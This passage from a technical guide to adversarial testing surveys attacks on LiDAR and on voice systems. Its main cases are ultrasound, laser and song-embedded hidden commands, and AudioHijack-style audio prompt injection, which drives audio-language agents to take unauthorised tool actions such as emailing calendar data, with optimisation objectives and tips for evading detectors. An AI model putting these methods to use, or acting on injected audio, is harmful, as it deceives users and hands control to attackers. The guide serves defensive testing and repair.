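None of these studies attacked a commercial robotaxi. Sato and colleagues could not test Waymo's LiDARs because the company does not sell them. Before publishing the high-speed attack, the same group informed companies with fully or partly self-driving vehicles that use LiDAR. The group also noted that robotaxis may have their own countermeasures. The results on Autoware and Apollo are a reason to test robotaxis, but an operator cannot use them to estimate how often an attack on one would succeed.

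The outcome could differ for a robotaxi, which may combine LiDAR with cameras and radar. No road test in these studies showed that a laser could hide an object from all three. Extra LiDARs may help less than they seem to, because manufacturers avoid overlapping scans, which may leave only one sensor covering each area. Curves and hills would make it harder to keep a laser on target, but a mirror placed at a junction doesn't have to follow the car.

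An operator has the most reason to start with hiding attacks. Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi can use traffic cones, as the man in Denver did, and hardly needs a tracking laser, but there is no equally simple way to make a car drive at a pedestrian it would normally detect. The operator could first erase points from its own recordings to find out how many must disappear before the software fails to brake, then use a laser on a closed track with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. The same tests could easily include mirrors and covered sensor windows.

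## Testing voice systems against hidden commands

A microphone has the same basic weakness as a LiDAR because it registers any signal in the right form, whoever sent it. Hidden commands matter when a person nearby could hear an audible command and cancel it. They also matter when the sound is in a file that the user plays or uploads, because the attacker then doesn't have to be near the device.

### From sound to text or tokens

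As Carlini, Mishra and colleagues explain in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), a conventional speech recogniser works in four steps. It first filters out near-silence and frequencies beyond the range of the human voice. It then cuts the remaining audio into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers describing its main frequencies. Next, a model estimates which speech sounds or letters the frames contain. The final step ranks the possible texts by grammar and likely word order.

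DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, gives every frame a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank. A spoken letter usually lasts several frames, so the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. For example, the frames h, h, blank, i, i become "hi". Many sequences of frames produce the same text, so the probability of a phrase $p$ is a sum over all of them:

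$$P(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p}\; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi$ is a sequence that reduces to $p$, and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of the symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. The negative logarithm of this sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. Developers train the system by minimising this loss for the correct text, and an attacker can minimise it for any other text.

An audio-language model takes sound directly as input. Some convert the sound into codes from a fixed list, and others into continuous numbers. The language model then processes the result together with the user's typed or spoken request, so there may be no transcript for a filter to check.

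An attacker can exploit these systems in four ways:

- Noise that only the machine understands. A recogniser discards much of the detail that people use to follow speech. An attacker can keep the features the software needs and destroy the rest.
- Signals that people can't hear. Microphones respond to ultrasound and even to light.
- Small changes to ordinary speech or music. A person hears a song, while the recogniser outputs a command.
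- Sound that steers an audio-language model. The attacker alters a recording that a user will ask the model to analyse, and the model's answer then follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's.

### Noise that phones accept as speech

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues reduced spoken commands to the features that recognisers commonly use, then turned those features back into sound. They adjusted the process until a phone still recognised the command but they found it hard to understand. They then played these sounds about three metres from two phones running Google's recogniser, with background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. They also had online workers transcribe the same sounds.

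| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, distorted | People, normal speech | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The researchers thought the distorted "call 911" was unintelligible, but nearly everyone understood it. People who design an attack are therefore poor judges of how well they have hidden a command.

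The researchers used full knowledge of Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, to make commands that were much harder for people to understand. They did this by using as few frames as possible for each speech sound. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 plays from a loudspeaker half a metre away in a quiet room. Only 1 of 377 transcriptions by people had the right meaning. When the researchers placed a command between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most took it for noise. Generating one command took 32 hours because the method repeatedly played the sound through the loudspeaker and corrected it.

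### Ultrasound and laser light

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, moved spoken commands into ultrasound, above the range of human hearing. Their attack exploits the microphone rather than the recogniser. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to its input $s$, but a real one adds a small squared term:

$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s + B\,s^2$$

The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$ and varies its strength in step with the voice signal $m(t)$, so that $s = (1+m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$. Squaring this gives

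$$B\,s^2 = \frac{B}{2}\big(1+m(t)\big)^2 + \frac{B}{2}\big(1+m(t)\big)^2\cos(4\pi f_c t)$$

The device filters out the second part because its frequency is too high. Multiplying out the first part gives $B\,m(t)$, the original voice at ordinary frequencies, along with a distorted copy that makes the voice less clear. The filter meant to block ultrasound can't remove the voice, because it has already returned to ordinary frequencies when the signal reaches the filter.

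The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 device models tested, including phones, an Amazon Echo and a car. The maximum distance at which it worked ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres, and differed even between two phones of the same model, at 21 and 30 centimetres. Noise reduced success. An Apple Watch accepted "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise. With some settings, part of the signal leaked into the audible range and sounded like crickets.

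In *Light Commands*, Sugawara and colleagues (2020) used a laser instead of ultrasound. If the beam's brightness varies in step with a voice signal, a microphone it hits produces an electrical signal as if it had picked up speech. They controlled devices running Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant from up to 110 metres away. The attack is silent, but it needs a clear line of sight to the microphone.

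### Commands inside speech and music

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as phrases of their choice. They minimised the CTC loss for the new phrase together with the size of the change, and tightened a limit on the change's loudness after each success. They tried 10 random phrases for each of 100 recordings, and DeepSpeech transcribed all 1,000 exactly as intended. On average, the change peaked 31 decibels below the recording, at about 3% of its peak amplitude. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took a smaller change, and making it transcribe classical music as speech took a larger one. A single gradient step could cause errors but could not produce a chosen phrase, so the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues found in image networks explains less here.

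In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid 12 commands in 26 songs. When they fed the files directly to Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, it transcribed every word of the commands. To prepare songs for playback, they added random noise during the optimisation. They then played the songs from three loudspeakers, 1.5 metres from an iPhone that recorded the sound for Kaldi. Kaldi transcribed 60% to 96% of the command words correctly from these recordings.

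These percentages count words, so they overstate how often a whole command would have worked. One ten-word command, for a credit card payment, scored 90% on the best loudspeaker. If each word had an independent 90% chance, the complete command would be recognized about 35% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher. Songs containing "open the door" and "good night" also worked on iFLYTEK Input, a commercial phone app, but "airplane mode on" did not.

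Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2019), used masking, the effect by which a loud tone makes quieter tones of similar pitch inaudible. Masking is why MP3 files can leave out part of the sound. For each moment and frequency band, the researchers calculated how loud a change could be before people would hear it, and they kept the perturbation close to that threshold. When they fed files directly into Kaldi, the attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases. It took less than two minutes for a ten-second recording.

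In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked commercial voice assistants, including Google Home and Amazon Echo, without access to the underlying models. They trained a small surrogate model on the answers to about 1,500 queries and combined it with an open-source recogniser. For 98% of the commands they tried, they found at least one adversarial example that worked on the target.

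| Attack | Worked over the air | Worked on a commercial product | What listeners noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Voice Commands, black-box | Yes | Two phones | Noise; 22% to 94% understood the command |
| Hidden Voice Commands, white-box | Yes | No | Noise; almost nobody understood it |
| DolphinAttack | Yes | Phones, speakers and a car | Nothing, unless sound leaked into the audible range |
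| Audio Adversarial Examples | No | No | Not measured; the change was quiet |
| CommanderSong | Yes | One phone app | 65% found the songs for playback abnormal; nobody understood the command |
| Psychoacoustic hiding | No | No | Nobody understood the command |
| Devil's Whisper | Yes | Several assistants | Designed to pass as music |
| Light Commands | By light, up to 110 metres | Several assistants | No sound |

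### Surviving the air and staying inaudible

Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones all alter sound, which can stop a faint perturbation from working, while a louder one is easier to notice. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when played aloud. Even in digital tests, the perturbation had to be about 10 decibels louder to withstand a little added noise and 15 decibels louder to withstand MP3 compression, or roughly three and six times the original amplitude.

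CommanderSong used a much stronger change in songs designed for playback than in files for direct input, and more listeners noticed it. In the files, the change had at most 4% of the song's power, and 15% to 28% of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the type of music. In the songs for playback, it had about 70% of the song's power, and 65% of listeners noticed. Yet a clearly audible attack can still avoid suspicion, since many of these listeners blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and only 2% thought that the noise came from the song itself.

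Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tried to achieve both aims at once. His attack optimised each sound over more than 700 simulated rooms, much as the attacks on road signs average over viewing conditions. It also allowed for the limits of loudspeakers and microphones and shifted the starting time at random. To the CTC loss it added a masking penalty:

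$$L = L_{\text{CTC}} + \lambda\,\big\|\max\big(F(\delta) - M,\,0\big)\big\|_2$$

$F(\delta)$ is the strength of the change in each frequency band at each moment, $M$ is the corresponding hearing threshold, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the thresholds in three bands are 30, 45 and 20, and the change measures 28, 50 and 15. Only the second band exceeds its threshold, by 5, so the penalty is $5\lambda$. Making the other two bands quieter would not reduce it.

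Protopopov played each sound ten times through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it on a laptop. Without the masking penalty, none of the plays produced the exact phrase. With $\lambda = 0.15$, four out of ten did, but the change was still audible as noise. He had aimed for $\lambda = 1$ but gave up because the number of optimisation steps grew too fast. Without the simulated rooms, every play failed, and without the time shifts, only one in ten succeeded.

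Surprisingly, the attack was more reliable with a penalty on audible changes. The version with the penalty ran for 11.5 hours and the other for only one, so the extra optimisation may have helped more than the masking did. The 40% success rate also comes from only ten plays, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%.

Spoiling a transcript is easier than making a system transcribe an exact command. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) designed an attack on live transcription that uses a language model to predict the next words from the first few seconds of speech. It then generates three seconds of interference in an average of 0.6 seconds. In tests on recorded speech, the attack raised the share of wrong words from 2% to 35.6% at its strongest setting. The interference had 1% of the speech's power, but power is only a rough guide to what people can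 hear, so a tester would still need listeners to judge whether it is noticeable.

### How AudioHijack takes over an audio-language model

An attacker can avoid the problems of playback by putting the altered sound in a file. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, called AudioHijack. A user might ask an assistant to summarise a meeting or identify a song from a recording the attacker has altered. The attacker can't see or change the user's request, but tries to make the model produce a particular response, such as a false statement, a link to a phishing site or an instruction to send an email. If the model can use tools, the surrounding software may carry out that instruction as though the user had asked for it.

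In simplified form, AudioHijack minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[L(M(x',c),\,r)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\|x' - x*h\|_2 \;+\; \beta\,\max(\kappa - W,\,0)$$

where $x'$ is the altered recording, $c$ a user's request, $M$ the model and $r$ the response the attacker wants. The first term averages the loss over many sample requests, because a recording optimised for a single request often fails on others. The last term concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the model's next word. $W$ is the attention on the recording, and the attack pays a penalty whenever it falls below $\kappa$. This keeps the user's request from outweighing the altered sound.

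AudioHijack alters the recording with short echoes instead of adding noise. The middle term hides the change by penalizing results that differ from $x*h$, the original as it might sound in a room with natural echo. Some models also choose sound codes from a fixed list, which blocks the gradient. For these models, the attack uses a weighted mixture of codes as a smooth approximation of that choice, a technique similar to BPDA.

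The researchers optimised each recording on 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. The exception was SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%, probably because its list of only 1,000 sound codes leaves less room for small changes. In a comparison on one model, Voxtral-Mini, recordings optimised for a single pair of requests had success rates of 18% to 65% on new requests, compared with at least 77% for recordings optimised on many requests.

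An attack can work by altering only a small part of a long recording. In 58% of cases, changing 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording made the smallest model output the false claim that it could not hear anything. Changing 30 seconds raised the rate to 89%.

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The agents took unauthorised actions with tools in 58%, 65% and 41% of attempts. These actions included searching the web, downloading a file and emailing calendar entries to a stranger. The researchers had defined the tools themselves and used harmless placeholder addresses. They sent only recordings that had already worked on a local model, so the percentages measure how often those recordings also worked on the commercial agents. An attacker can select recordings in the same way, so the figures are relevant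 to a real attack.

These attacks depend on inspecting the target model or a closely related one. For two of the agents, the researchers had a local version of nearly the same model. The third, Voxtral-Small, shares its sound-processing part with the local model but has a different language model, and the attack produced a working phishing link only 14% of the time. The attacks still transfer poorly between unrelated model families. The results therefore matter most for products built on open models and provide little evidence about closed models with no public relative.

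The evidence that people wouldn't notice AudioHijack is weaker than the evidence that it works. Chen and colleagues calculated sound quality instead of testing human listeners. They also compared each altered recording with an echoing version of the original, so the measures exclude the echo, which a listener might notice. They tested all the attacks as digital files and played none through a loudspeaker.

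Attacks on audio-language models can also waste computing power without issuing a command. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered speech so that a model would keep generating output, much of it meaningless silence. On two open models, the output reached the limit of 1,024 tokens in 84% to 87% of attempts, while output for unaltered speech averaged about 200 tokens. The attacker needs full access to the model, and a strict limit on output length would contain the damage.

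### A test plan for a voice product

The tester should start by identifying every way sound can enter the product, because an attack that works through one may fail through another.

| Way in | Sounds to test | Conditions to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone in a room | Plain recordings, distorted commands, altered songs, ultrasound | Loudspeaker, distance, room, background noise |
| Uploaded file | Altered speech and music | File format, compression, the user's request |
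| Call or online meeting | Altered speech from one participant | Call software, other voices, connection quality |
| Radio, television or online video | Altered songs and advertisements | Receiver, volume, distance |

Microphone tests should start with a plain recording of a command, since an attacker doesn't need to disguise the command if the room is empty. The tester can then feed altered files directly into the product to see whether the model is vulnerable at all, before playing them aloud. If an attack works only as a file, playback stopped it, and a better loudspeaker might change the result.

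Playing a sound ten times in each of ten rooms would give a much better idea of how the product behaves in customers' homes than playing it 100 times in one room. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues found a correlation of over 99% between the features of repeated recordings of the same sound, so 100 plays in one room are less informative than they seem. The rooms should differ in size and furniture, and the tester should include several units of the product, since the distance at which DolphinAttack worked varied even between two phones of the same model.

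A command with a low success rate per play can still be dangerous, because a song can repeat it several times and, as with false road signs, one success is enough. If each play had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one of five plays would work 92% of the time. In practice the plays won't be fully independent, so the tester should also play complete songs and count how many trigger the command at least once.

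Listener tests should ask separately whether people notice anything odd and whether they understand the command. The listeners should not know the words in advance, and no one should hear both the plain and the hidden version of a command. Some recordings should be unaltered, because people will report noise in those too. One group should hear the sounds once while doing something else, as people do at home, and another should be able to replay them with headphones. If none of 204 listeners understands a command, as in the CommanderSong survey, the true share of people who would understand it could still be about 1.5%. That is negligible for an attack on one home, but for a song with a million listeners it could mean 15,000 people who might raise the alarm.

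A product can also obey commands that nobody meant to give. Amazon's devices have reacted to purchase commands in television commercials, according to Schönherr and colleagues. To measure how often a product activates by mistake, the tester can leave it running near ordinary television, radio and conversation. If it never does so in 300 hours, the true rate could still be one mistake per 100 hours, or about one every 25 days in a home where the television is on four hours a day. The tester should repeat this measurement after any change to the wake word or the filters. The tester should also count how often the product ignores real users, including people with different accents.

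The last part of the plan covers what a hijacked command can do. The tester lists every action the product can take, alone and in combination, and tries to trigger the most harmful ones using test accounts. Recording each stage separately helps the tester see where attacks fail, which the overall success rate doesn't show. Chen and colleagues did this when they tried to make Voxtral-Mini read a calendar and email its contents. The model called the tools in 63% of trials. Of those calls, 97% had the correct format, and 96% of the correctly formatted calls ran with the right details, for an overall success rate of 59%. Most of the failures occurred at the first stage, often because the model asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

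### How well voice protections work

Speaker verification checks whether the right person is talking. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which activated it. They also built a working "Hey Siri" from pieces of other words in the same voice, such as "city" and "carry". These tests used an old phone, so they don't show how good current systems are, but voice cloning has also improved since then. At the time, Siri checked only the wake phrase, so anyone could speak the command that followed. A product that verifies speakers should therefore check the whole command. Even then, speaker verification can't stop AudioHijack, because the real user makes the request and the attack is in the recording.

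Filters and detectors look for signs of the attack in the sound or in the model's behaviour:

| Protection | Attack in the test | Effect on the attack | Cost or false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly removing 8% of the sound samples | Distorted commands | Correct transcription fell from 42% to 27% | About 1% fewer normal commands recognised |
| Lowering the sampling rate to 70% | CommanderSong, over the air | Success fell to 8% | 91% recognition of the input remained |
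| Classifier for distorted speech | Hidden Voice Commands | Caught 99.8% of black-box and 69% of white-box commands | 0.2% false alarms |
| Classifier for ultrasonic commands | DolphinAttack | Caught 7 of 7 | None in 7 normal recordings |
| Asking the model to review its own answer | AudioHijack | Caught 28% | 4% false alarms |
| Checking the model's attention | AudioHijack | Caught 93% | 98% of alarms were correct |

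The ultrasound classifier caught seven out of seven, but with so few tests, its true detection rate could be as low as 65%. A better microphone can be more reliable than a classifier, because it can stop ultrasound before it turns into speech. An iPhone 6 Plus resisted the control commands in the DolphinAttack tests. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes another method, EarArray, which detects ultrasonic commands by how quickly ultrasound fades as it travels. None of these measures helps against an altered song, whose command is already in the audible range.

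Even a low false-alarm rate can make a detector unusable. If a service handles 10,000 harmless recordings a day, this detector's 4% rate means 400 false alarms, and the detector still misses 72% of attacks. Warning the model in its prompt about injected instructions helped even less, lowering AudioHijack's success by under 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour.

The attention check was the best defence that Chen and colleagues tried, but an attacker who knows about it can design the attack to draw less of the model's attention. In a test of attacks adapted this way, the share caught fell from 93% to 69%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 points. The check also requires access to the model's internal values, which a company renting a model from another provider may not have. Most of the older filters have not been tested against adapted attacks. Carlini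 and Wagner's noise-resistant and MP3-resistant examples suggest that attackers could get past many of these filters, though the change to the audio would be louder.

Confirmation prompts can work even if the detector fails, but if the assistant always accepts a spoken "yes", the attacker can add one to the recording. In 2016, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues considered using random spoken puzzles (audio CAPTCHAs) instead. Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of the Google puzzles they tried, and speech recognition has improved since then. A beep or a flashing light after each command is hard for an attacker to conceal, but people may learn to ignore it. It also comes too late if the action can't be undone.

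A stronger confirmation prompt uses a channel that the attacker's sound can't reach, such as a button on the user's phone, and shows exactly what the assistant is about to do. The software that runs the tools should enforce this step, because a hijacked model might skip it. Voxtral-Mini often asked for confirmation without being instructed to, yet the calendar attack still succeeded in 59% of trials. Asking every time would make a voice assistant tedious to use, so the product can require the button only for actions such as unlocking doors, spending money and sending private data.

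## Repairing the weaknesses found and testing again

A developer whose system fails its test can retrain the model, switch to one whose answers come with a proof, filter the inputs, or limit the damage that mistakes can do. Any of these changes can hide a weakness instead of removing it, so the repaired system needs another test.

The developer should look at the failures first, because some of them may not be errors. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network with a budget of 8/255. Three of the researchers labelled the altered pictures, as did GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. By their criteria, 727 of the pictures no longer showed the original class. Some had become unclear, and others clearly showed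 something else. Training a network to keep the old labels on such pictures would teach it errors. Leaving out these 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The higher figure may be too high, since a different perturbation might fool the network on a left-out picture without changing what it shows.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is the usual repair. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, call it the most reliable and widely used defence. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation the attacker may make:

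$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, one training step goes as follows:

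1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled pictures.
2. Add a random perturbation to each picture, within the budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the network's parameters fixed and take ten PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss.
4. Hold the altered pictures fixed and calculate the TRADES loss from the original labels and the network's outputs on both versions of each picture.
5. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters, and adjust them to lower it.

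The next batch needs new perturbations, because the network has changed.

In the stop-sign classifier with 1,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, an attack with a budget of 0.01 lowers the picture's score $s$ from 0.6 to −0.4. A common loss for two classes, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, then rises from 0.44 to 0.91. At a score of −0.4, this loss falls by about 0.60 for each unit the score rises. With a learning rate of 0.001, a training step on the altered picture adds 0.001 × 0.60 times each altered input value to the matching weight. If the squares of these input values add up to 300, the score rises by 0.001 × 0.60 × 300 = 0.18. The worst score within the budget is now −0.22, and two more steps on the same picture bring it above zero. In real training, progress is much slower because the other pictures in the batch pull the weights in different directions.

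### The cost in computation and ordinary accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust networks also need far more data. The best network in the study, the RobustBench leader trained on 300 million generated pictures, took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train, even though it only sorts pictures of 32 × 32 pixels into ten classes. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary networks score close to 100%.

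The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described are one possible explanation for the lost accuracy. Suppose an object's shape identifies its class 90% of the time and a faint texture does so 98% of the time, but an attacker can reverse the texture within the budget. A network that relies on the texture scores 98% on ordinary pictures and 0% under attack, while one that relies on the shape scores 90% on both. Adversarial training pushes the network towards the shape, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 98% towards 90%.

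Part of the loss in accuracy may be avoidable. Luo and colleagues found that removing the background lowers accuracy on many ImageNet classes but slightly raises it on some. Their training method adjusts for this effect for each image, and they report higher accuracy than comparable methods with and without an attack.

### What larger models and more data can achieve

To see how far scale could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. For pictures of perfect quality, one of their formulas for the loss is

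$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only $E$ remains. The researchers convert this remaining loss to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

People would do no better on these attacked pictures, by the same paper's estimate. The three researchers who labelled them would average 90.46% accuracy, assuming that people correctly label every picture the network got right. The limit therefore seems to come largely from pictures that the attack has spoiled. The human estimate is rough, since all three researchers worked on the study. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. A better training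 method could change this estimate.

The formulas are also useful for smaller compute budgets. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, using the same training compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the compute to run.

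Ordinary large-scale training also helps, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to about 22 billion images. Robustness grew with the logarithm of both data and model size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the data or model size by the same factor again. The attacks include common image corruptions, so the test differs from AutoAttack.

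### Protection against untrained kinds of change

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes used in training. The network that Durgule trained at a budget of 0.1 and the MNIST defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss both failed against changes outside their budgets. In the comparison of 36 models, adversarial fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on adversarial examples) improved robustness to structural changes but not to colour changes.

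The inner maximisation in adversarial training covers only perturbations with $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$, so the loss does not penalise errors on a rotated picture, a sticker or a coloured light. A developer can add these changes to the search and train on whichever one raises the loss most for each picture. Searching three kinds of change takes about three times as much computation as searching one, and the network may lose more accuracy on unaltered pictures. The developer of a road-sign camera would do better to use that computation on simulated stickers and changing light than on invisible changes to pixels.

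### Proof by randomised smoothing

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound because it covers every perturbation within a stated distance.

Randomised smoothing provides such proofs for any classifier, however large. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the original classifier $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

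$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of any other class. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

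Suppose that the noise strength is 0.5 and the top class has a probability of at least 0.99. Every other class then has a probability of at most 0.01. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.326, the certified radius is

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16$$

The proof works because a change to the picture moves all of its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, the classifier's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. The top class's probability then falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.5, to 63% after a move of 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16. The top class therefore remains the most common answer for any move smaller than 1.16.

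A radius of 1.16 is small for a large picture. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows each to move by

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0030$$

or about 0.76 of a grey level. Covering the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 on such a picture would require a radius of 12.2. The certificate does allow larger changes in fewer places, but a sticker of 50 × 50 pixels has 7,500 values, and each could change by only about 3.4 grey levels. A black strip on a white sign is far outside the guarantee.

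### Results and running costs of smoothing

The probability has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, establishing a probability of at least 0.99 at this level of confidence takes 688 copies. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

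Classifying a picture without certifying it is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the smoothed classifier gave no answer for 12% of pictures. An attacker can make this happen much more often by altering pictures so that two classes get almost equal numbers of votes, so the tester should count missing answers as well as wrong ones.

Certified accuracy has improved considerably since 2019, when the best ImageNet results were 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for newer systems, which use a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies before classifying them. The paper's method uses one smoothed classifier to choose the noise strength for each picture and another to classify the picture with that noise. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii.

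| L2 radius | Noise fixed at 0.5 | Noise fixed at 1.0 | Noise chosen for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

More noise extends the guarantee but hides more of the picture, so fewer answers are correct. With noise of 0.5, even complete agreement among the 10,000 copies used here certifies a radius of only about 1.6, which explains the zero in the last row. Choosing the noise for each picture keeps most of the ordinary accuracy and still certifies some pictures at 2.0. But fixed noise of 0.5 did slightly better up to a radius of 1.5 and required less computation, so a developer whose threat model covers only a small radius gains nothing from the more complicated method.

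### Exact verification of small networks

Verification software instead calculates what a network can output over a whole range of inputs. For example, a tiny network might have two input values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which an attacker can set anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One internal unit outputs $x_1 - x_2$ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for $x_2 - x_1$. The network's score is 0.3 minus both outputs, and its answer is correct if the score is positive.

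Each unit can output at most 0.2. Treating them separately gives a lower bound on the score of 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is too low to rule out an attack. The software then splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second unit outputs zero; otherwise, the first does. The score is at least 0.1 in both cases, so no attack can succeed. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them may produce more than a billion. Good verifiers use tighter bounds to rule out most cases early.

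*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems with no incorrect results. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

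These totals make verification look easier than it is, because they include many small networks and narrow questions. The winner settled 99 of 100 problems in one set, where a camera moves by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. It also proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but some of these allowed changes to only one pixel. On 45 traffic-sign problems, no verifier produced a proof, while the winner found counterexamples for 36. Those problems used only nine photographs, so the results cannot give a failure rate for sign recognition in general.

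Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this costs accuracy. The competition included six such networks, and these are the most accurate under proof at each budget:

| Data and L-infinity budget | Ordinary accuracy | Proven robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network with proven robustness has ordinary accuracy about 36 points lower than the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. A stronger attack could lower the latter's robust accuracy of 73.71%, but not the 35.49% proven for the former. Even on these six networks, the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

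Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The developer can check a counterexample by running it through the network. A proof is harder to check, so an important one is worth repeating with a second, independently written verifier.

### Detectors, input cleaning and randomness

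A detector tries to reject adversarial examples before the model acts on them. Given the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, a tester should treat a new one as part of the system under attack. If $D(x)$ is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker can search for a perturbation that maximises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

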